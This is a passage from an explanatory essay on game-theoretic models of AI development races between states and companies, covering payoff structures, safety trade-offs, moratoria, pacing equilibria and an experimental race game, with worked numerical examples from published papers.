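A state that falls behind could also lose jobs. If the winner's companies took over the loser's export markets, work would move from the loser to the winner, which raises *W*. In the stag hunt, raising *W* from 10 to 20 increases the value of racing alone from 8.5 to 17. This exceeds the expected loss of 15 from catastrophe, so a state now does better to race even if its rival pauses, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

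If the job losses make defeat worse without making victory more attractive, they can lead a state to join a race but not to start one, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of falling behind. For example, suppose that in the game where pausing is dominant, defeat is now worth −20 and victory is still worth 10. If two racing states would finish level, A now does better to join a race, because racing lowers its payoff by 10 but avoids an expected loss of 16 from defeat. It still has no reason to start one, so the game becomes a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly finds that fear of defeat, however great, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

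Both economic effects can operate together. With *E* at 6, pausing was dominant in what had been the prisoner's dilemma. If lost markets also raise *W* from 10 to 12, the value of racing after the economic loss is 5.4, which exceeds the loss of 5 from the danger, so racing is dominant again. Whether a forecast that AI will destroy jobs supports racing or pausing therefore depends on which country would lose the jobs and whether pausing would save them.

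### Where the model is too simple

The model treats each country as a single player, but Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also plays a game against its domestic opponents, with a presidential election every four years. It may choose policies that help it in the next election over ones that serve the country's long-term interest. The model also leaves out other countries. If A and B both paused but a third state raced anyway, they would still face catastrophe or defeat, so a pause would be worth less to them.

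A and B are also equally capable, which the real rivals may not be. Suppose A is behind in the prisoner's dilemma and would probably lose if both states raced. Racing is still its best reply to a racing rival if it has more than a 25 percent chance of winning. Below that, the added danger outweighs the reduced risk of defeat. If B is behind instead, A has a stronger reason to race against it than if the two were equally capable.

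Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a close contest should make states more cautious. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the rival ten miles away, might reasonably run. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. This is a good argument for a truce, and it fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states prefer parity to a race with even chances. But a close contest doesn't make it any safer to stop alone, and Goldstein and Salib themselves say that the runners should "run like mad" if they cannot cancel.

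The model has a single prize that settles the contest for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the prize would be so decisive. AI may improve in many steps, so a state could dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one a single step behind. The rival could also keep the lead short through theft or sabotage. If they are right, *W* is smaller than supporters of racing believe. In the prisoner's dilemma, lowering *W* from 10 to 5 would be enough to make pausing dominant.

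Goldstein and Salib consider the opposite possibility, that the value of a lead grows faster than the lead itself. An AI 10 percent better than the rival's might bring four times the benefit of one 5 percent better, especially if its owner could use it to speed up further research. Evenly matched states would then gain little from a small lead, while a state already well ahead would have a strong reason to keep racing.

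Both states in the model know the risks, but real governments have to guess them. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent if one state races and 30 percent if both do, so each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If both governments believe the figures are 5 and 10 percent, they will think they are in a prisoner's dilemma and race. Each will expect a payoff of −10, but the true expected payoff is −30. Trust would not fix this, because each government would want to race even if it were sure the other would pause.

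A government's confidence in its own engineers can give it another reason to race. If A thinks its AI would be much safer than B's, it may conclude that the world would be safer if A joined the race and won. A then believes that racing lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the more A wants to race. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". Both governments can have it, even though at most one of them can be right about having the safer AI.

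The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe. If the stag hunt had an 8 percent chance of catastrophe even when both states paused, perhaps because some companies carried on in secret, starting a race would add only 7 percentage points to the risk. The prize of 8.5 would outweigh that, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. An unreliable pause therefore leaves some of the danger in place and also weakens the states' reason to keep to it.

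Finally, A and B choose once and cannot enforce an agreement. Real governments can watch each other and change speed, so they can reward restraint or respond to cheating. An enforceable agreement would change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 4.5 for racing would make pausing dominant, as an economic loss of that size does. In a stag hunt, neither state would want to break the agreement as long as it believed the other was keeping it.

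### "If we stop, they will not"

The political argument for racing is that the rival would race even if we paused, so we should race too. The prediction about the rival can be right even if the recommendation to race is wrong, and vice versa.

| Game | Would the rival race if it expected us to pause? | Should we race if the rival does? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes |
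| Chicken | Yes | No |
| Pausing is dominant | No | No |

The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of these games in which the prediction and the recommendation are both right whatever each side expects of the other. In a stag hunt, the prediction can be self-fulfilling, because each government has good reason to race if it believes the other will never stop. In chicken, the prediction may well be correct, but it is a reason to pause.

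According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing usually rests on four assumptions: that AGI is possible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. None of these concerns the risk that racing adds, so even if all four are true, racing is the best reply only if the expected loss from defeat is greater than the expected harm from that added risk plus any economic loss that pausing would avoid.

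The argument also supports racing less strongly than it seems to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival races gets −10 if it races too and −14.5 if it doesn't. That gives it a reason to race, but also a reason to look hard for a way to get both states back to 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government has that certainty. A rival that sees a state race has more reason to think it must race too, and a state that holds back can still try to deter its rival or offer to cooperate. If B copied A, A would be choosing between a race by both and a pause by both, and the pause is better in all four games.

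Pausing can be A's better choice even if B might not follow. Suppose A faces the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and knows that B will race if A does, but is unsure what B will do if A visibly pauses. B might pause too if it fears a catastrophe more than A has assumed. A would do better to pause if the chance of B then pausing were above 31 percent.

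## What published models say about racing for a dangerous prize

States A and B could only race or pause, but a real competitor can also choose how much of its safety work to cut. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), published as an Oxford report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016, models that choice. Most later work on AI races starts from its model.

### How much safety would each team give up?

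Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A reckless team therefore endangers the others only if it wins.

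A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, differences in skill usually decide the race, but if *μ* is 0.5, the weakest team could overtake a careful leader by dropping its precautions.

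Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1.

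With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams would take no risks, while four would each accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Lower enmity makes the race safer, and if *e* fell to 0.5, the four teams would take no risks.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risks. The most capable team still always wins, so the winning AI is very dangerous only if all the teams happen to be weak.

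If every team knows every team's capability, a leader ahead by *Δ* has to worry about the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its safety just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then get *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lost, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. To deter this, the leader has to lower its own safety to *Δ*/*e*. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

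With *μ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out exceptions. If skill matters little and the teams are not bitter enemies, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's. Extra teams can also help if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

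Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but governments can hardly choose it. It described AI research fairly well in 2013, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which methods would work, but developers now publish test results for most new frontier models.

### Adding luck and time

The highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker of two states a chance of getting lucky. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

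1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 88 percent if *m* is 10.

Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, so less decisive races are usually safer. It also means the earlier warning about information applies in fewer cases. In an example with strong enmity (0.9), open knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness helps, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less, and two states that learn they are close gain little by dropping precautions. As in the original results, learning their own capability never makes the states safer.

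Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster. They found that both states then take less care, because each one's precautions protect it less. In the model of A and B, a second independent hazard could instead persuade a state to stay out. The results differ because A's entry would add a new danger to the one B had created, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues divide responsibility for one danger between two states that are already racing.

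Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their discoveries. Once success looked likely, the United States spent heavily and put speed ahead of safety. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Both cases fit the model, though the missile case fits loosely because much of that contest was about building more of a weapon both sides already had. The researchers also chose the cases as illustrations rather than as a test of the model.

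The work on decisiveness implies that if governments believe progress is fast and certain, they will think a small lead matters more and take more risks to get it, even if that belief rests only on hype.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can also wait until they understand a technology better. An uneven race can then be more dangerous than a close one. The laggard holds back if it is only moderately hostile or has little chance of winning. But a laggard that is very hostile and fairly capable may gamble on a technology it does not understand, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could be more careful, and the shared danger would fall.

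Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. Suppose a weapon has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both governments consider that too dangerous to use. If engineers reduce the chance to 10 percent and one government then deploys the weapon, the actual danger rises from zero to 10 percent. Further improvements would make the world safer only once governments were using the weapon anyway. In all three models, however, making the rivals less hostile never increases the danger and often reduces it.

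### A moratorium in each state's own interest

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because human extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival. They ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest.

One of two states has a capability lead of *Δ*, which may be zero. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level *s* of 0.85. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score, but if that state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of winning follows the same formula as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues write 1/*m* as *σ* and call it technological uncertainty. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. The winner's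 advantage, *W*, ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

Let *r* be the chance that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which shows how much racing improves the odds. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

*C* ≥ *rW*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

If the rival races, it does better to pause when

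*C* ≥ *rsW*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

A state should therefore be more willing to race if winning matters more, if its rival is stronger, or if skill counts for more than luck. The table gives the smallest value of *C* at which each state should pause, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. On this scale, the catastrophe that threatened A and B would have a *C* of 4.5.

| Lead | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Laggard, if the leader races |
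|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always pause | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the states are equal and *C* is below 1.6, both race. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause, whatever each expects the other to do. Between those values they face a stag hunt, where a moratorium holds if each trusts the other to keep it.

A lead makes the two states behave differently. With a lead of 0.1, a moratorium can hold once *C* reaches 2.8, because the laggard is then willing to pause if the leader does. Once *C* reaches 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too, so the moratorium no longer depends on trust. With a lead of 0.2 and *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning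 from 12 percent to 38 percent.

A, by contrast, did better to stay out of the race if it was too far behind, because its AI could add to the danger even if A lost. In the moratorium model only the winner's AI is dangerous, so a competitor that races and loses does no harm. Whether a competitor that is far behind should give up therefore depends on whether a losing project could still cause a catastrophe.

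The model has a serious weakness as an argument for a moratorium, because a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence first. If the two states are equal, the pausing state has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that races. Pausing alone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent only because this careful state sometimes wins. If it stopped work entirely, its rival would win for certain and the probability would stay at 15 percent. Racing would then be the best reply to a racing rival no matter how large *C* was.

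The case for a joint halt holds despite this objection. Suppose the states are equal, *W* is 1, and staying level is worth 0.5 to each. A state that broke the halt would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it would do better to keep the halt if *C* were above about 2.3.

Under the assumption that more danger brings more speed, doubling the risk of racing from 15 to 30 percent would also double what racing adds to a state's score. For equal states, the value of *C* needed to keep a joint pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.6, but the value needed to pause against a racing rival would rise from 8.9 to about 21.

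Abraham and colleagues had earlier modelled two identical countries that choose between a "baseline" and an "accelerated" route to AGI. They assumed that exactly one country will build AGI and that the other will still gain something from using it. They concluded that countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Roussel and colleagues agree, and add the differences between leader and laggard and the exact thresholds. "Baseline" is a better name than "moratorium" for a choice that lets a country carry on carefully.

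Roussel and colleagues think a real moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. This is decent evidence of public concern but weak evidence about the value of *C* that governments act on. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the paper's more hopeful judgements.

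### Why another model ends with almost no safety

Catalini and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model of an arms race, each state values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety falls to a minimum.

A simple example shows why states with this kind of payoff put no effort into safety. Suppose two states each have ten units of effort to divide between capability and safety, and each values its own capability minus 1.5 times its rival's. A state gains 1 for each unit it moves from safety to capability, whatever its rival does, so both put all ten units into capability. Each then gets 10 − 15 = −5. If both had put five units into safety, each would have got 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. The 1.5 multiplier makes the result worse but doesn't affect the choice, because neither state can reduce its rival's capability by putting effort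 into safety.

That payoff leaves out catastrophe. Suppose each unit moved away from safety also raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 200. A state would still gain 1 by moving a unit, but its expected loss from catastrophe would be 2, so both states would keep their precautions. This is the main reason the moratorium model can end in restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly found that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

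The result also depends on how soon the catastrophe would come. If it were ten years away and a government gave each year 10 percent less weight than the year before, the expected cost of 2 would count as only 0.7. That is less than the immediate gain of 1, so the state would give up its precautions after all. In the moratorium model, victory and catastrophe arrive together, which makes restraint more attractive than it would be if the benefits came first. (Some models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let competitors change speed as the danger grows.)

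As with A and B, a state that takes the catastrophe into account may still race if it cannot make the catastrophe less likely. In Tan's model, players race even in what he calls the "suicide region", where they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. A greater danger makes this region larger, because it worsens the expected result without changing anyone's decision. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, partly because they think the race itself creates much of the danger, so a state can reduce the danger by holding back.

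### Numbers that nobody has measured

Roussel and colleagues based their figure of 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess from such answers, but the models use separate estimates of the chance of catastrophe if one state races, if both do and if neither does, which answers to a general question about the future of AI don't provide.

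The winner's advantage is just as uncertain. The nearest precedent may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, which did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. This suggests that *W* could be well below 1 even for a revolutionary weapon, though the comparison may not hold if AI can improve itself. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 would reduce the *C* needed for one state to pause while its rival races, from 8.9 to 5.9.

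The role of luck is even harder to measure, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their model one of the two states always builds it, so *σ* measures how much luck affects which one does. If *σ* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, equal states with *W* at 1 would need a *C* of only 2.2 to justify pausing against a racing rival. A government that put *C* at 5 should therefore pause whatever its rival does if *σ* is 0.2, but should race against a racing rival if *σ* is 0.1.

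## What changes when rivals can adjust their speed

Most of the models so far leave out that rivals can watch each other for months or years and change course. Suppose the bakers Anna and Ben have both been closing on Sundays. Ben would gain $100 each Sunday he opened alone, but if Anna started opening every Sunday too after one week, he would then lose $50 a week compared with both staying closed. He would be worse off overall by the third week after she responded, so he may do better to stay closed, even though opening is his dominant strategy on any single Sunday. If Anna took ten weeks to notice, he would gain $1,000 before she responded, and opening alone would be much more attractive.

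### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, applies this reasoning to two AI companies. At every moment each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Advancing at exactly that rate is called pacing.

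The danger depends on *D*, the distance between the leader's capability and the threshold. There is no danger at or below the threshold. Above it, the rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, stays level or rises as *D* grows. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. AI above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *A*′ earns profit at the rate

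exp(*αA* − *βA*′)

where *α* measures how much a company gains from its own progress and *β*, which is smaller, how much it loses from its rival's. Companies also discount future profit at a rate *r*.

Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so a company that pauses while an equally advanced rival races makes nobody safer. In the same way, state A could not make itself safer by pausing if its entry added no risk. But the companies have a reason for restraint that A lacked, because the rival can see a slowdown and respond to it.

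### When racing or pacing can last

Suppose first that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two companies race instead of pacing, each adds 1 − *g* to the yearly growth of its capability. Each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the hazard is below this figure, both prefer racing, and pacing cannot last because either company can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

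A leader whose rival will race anyway gives up (1 − *g*)*α* by slowing down, since the rival's progress will reduce its profit in either case. If the hazard exceeds this amount, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while, even though its rival is catching up, so racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium.

If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, the two cutoffs are 10 and 20 percent a year.

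| Hazard | Is racing for ever an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| 10–20% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 20% a year | No | Yes |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the rising hazard.

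In the middle range, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, where both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small lead paces until its rival draws level and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed down, which is enough to keep the race going.

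When pacing lasts, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader decides when to let it catch up, and may race a little longer first. Once they are level, both pause if they are above the threshold, and then pace along it. A company that breaks away can therefore expect only a temporary lead, unless it is willing to race forever.

### A path over four years

Suppose the companies each start at a capability of 11, and the threshold is 10. The hazard is 10 percent a year for each unit of capability above the threshold, and the companies discount profit at 25 percent a year. The effective hazard is then about 16 percent, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

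| Year | Safety threshold | Capability if both pause, then pace | Chance of disaster so far | Capability if both race | Chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11 | 7% | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 10% | 13 | 26% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10% | 14 | 41% |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 10% | 15 | 55% |

Safety catches up after two years, and pacing adds no danger from then on. After discounting future profit and allowing for the chance of disaster, each company values this path at about 5.1 times its current annual profit, compared with about 3.5 times for an endless race.

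If the companies started more than about 4.3 units above the threshold, both would prefer to race. Safety would need more than eight years to catch up, with an 84 percent chance of disaster in the meantime. If they waited, the companies would give up years of growth and probably be ruined anyway, so they would rather take the profits while they last. An agreement to pause may therefore fail if it comes too late, even though the danger is greatest then.

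### Why faster safety research may not be enough

Faster safety research usually makes pacing easier. In the example, racing for ever is still an equilibrium if the threshold rises by 0.6 a year instead of 0.5, but not if it rises by 0.75.

However, safety progress also makes the race less dangerous, which weakens the reason to stop. If the threshold rose almost as fast as the companies could race, they would stay only slightly above it for a long time. If the hazard were 2 percent a year per unit instead of 10, racing forever would remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress came to matching the companies' speed. The danger would disappear only if safety research fully kept up, which the model rules out by assuming that *g* is below 1.

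### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a company can race while its rival, unaware of this, continues to pace. A company that races through a one-year lag builds a lead of 1 − *g*, or half a unit in the example. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

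The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. With a constant hazard of 15 percent a year and the other numbers unchanged, pacing can survive a lag of up to about four years. At 11 percent, when pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about eight months. Above the upper cutoff of 20 percent, pacing can survive any lag, because a company does better to pace even if its rival has broken away. The companies could therefore gain by letting outsiders, such as independent evaluators, see their progress before release.

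More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a company that stops first is overtaken long before its rival finds out. Each company may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops.

In one of their examples, each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes three periods on average to arrive, both may still stop on an agreed date. If it takes one period, each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes half a period, a company does better by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. Moderately better monitoring can therefore make things worse, because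 it can lead each side to wait for the other to stop first.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the pressure to race into three parts. In the paper, three companies compete from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

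Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, the only reason not to wait would be impatience, which he sets at 0.25 percent a month. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals. That raises the required reduction by 0.50 percentage points. Delay also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

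| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies decide alone, but finishing early brings no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 7.5 points are therefore what remained after he accounted for the other two forces.

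The contest's importance also depends on whether the calculation removes it first or second. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it when companies already bear the full cost of the hazard they create closes only 39 percent. The average of these two shares is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead of 75. The contest matters in every version, but whether it matters most depends on the assumptions.

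Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves little. If one company nearly stops its capability research, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for such research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

He draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in his model it would not slow the race. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the companies would race harder. Adding a common rule on speed would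 lower it to about 4 percent.

Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. But the companies in his model choose one level of research for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of such punishment can make pacing last without outside enforcement, if the danger is great enough and the companies can see what their rivals are doing. Gan's argument is therefore strongest for a pledge that nobody monitors.

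### More companies, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total industry resources, more goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, as players do in Tan's "suicide region".

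Limiting each company's computing power may not help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI forward, but make it more or less dangerous depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, a company may use some of its extra resources for safety, according to an article by Dziuda's university, UChicago Harris (2026). The article also says that competitors should slow down if one company credibly commits to caution. Gan is less optimistic. In his model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large enough, but otherwise they speed up.

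In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. But Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the paper with Dziuda, had earlier used a different model and found that the danger arose once there were at least two competitors, and that adding more made everyone less reckless. So the effect of extra competitors is less certain than the recent papers alone suggest.

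### Which results apply to states?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes to both of their papers that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China. Root models those two countries directly, also as a series of interactions. Some of the results about companies should carry over to states, because they require only that rivals can observe and respond to each other. Like companies, states can sustain restraint more easily if they detect cheating quickly, and may find it harder to stop once their AI is far beyond what they can make safe.

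Governments may look further ahead than companies, which favours pacing. In the four-year example, cutting the discount rate from 25 to 21 percent would raise the effective hazard from about 16 to 17.5 percent. This is still below the 20 percent at which racing for ever stops being an equilibrium, so patience alone would not end the race. Leaders who face an election soon may not be patient either. A government that cares about its citizens' lives has a stronger reason for caution than the companies in the model, which count only their own lost profits.

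Secrecy is probably a bigger problem between states than between companies. A company has to release its AI eventually to earn money from it, so its rivals find out what it can do. A military or intelligence agency can use a system for years without announcing it. If the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, a delay of years before rivals find out would be too long.

The models do not include armed force, which is the biggest obstacle to applying them to states. A company that falls behind loses profit but can keep developing, whereas a state might fall behind a rival whose AI could disarm it, making its threat to resume racing useless. Pacing between states therefore requires each to discover cheating before the other gains a decisive advantage, which would be difficult if AI improved itself very fast. States can also threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres, which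 might deter cheating better than the threat of a renewed race but could also start a war.

The large benefit of Gan's common rule depends on an authority that can enforce it. A government can bind the companies on its own territory, but no authority can bind both the United States and China in the same way. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead, but he leaves foreign rivals out of the model. A country that published everything while its rival kept its work secret would give up its lead. Washington could also reduce competition among American companies by letting them merge, but they would still face competition from China.

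## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

The theoretical models assume that players know the payoffs and calculate correctly. To see how people and AI models actually behave, researchers have staged simulated races with members of the public, AI models and former officials.

### Two imaginary companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired participants and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

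In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player whose company had moved further by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

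Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a "setback" that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum was 60 percent, a player who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

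The table gives a player's average points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

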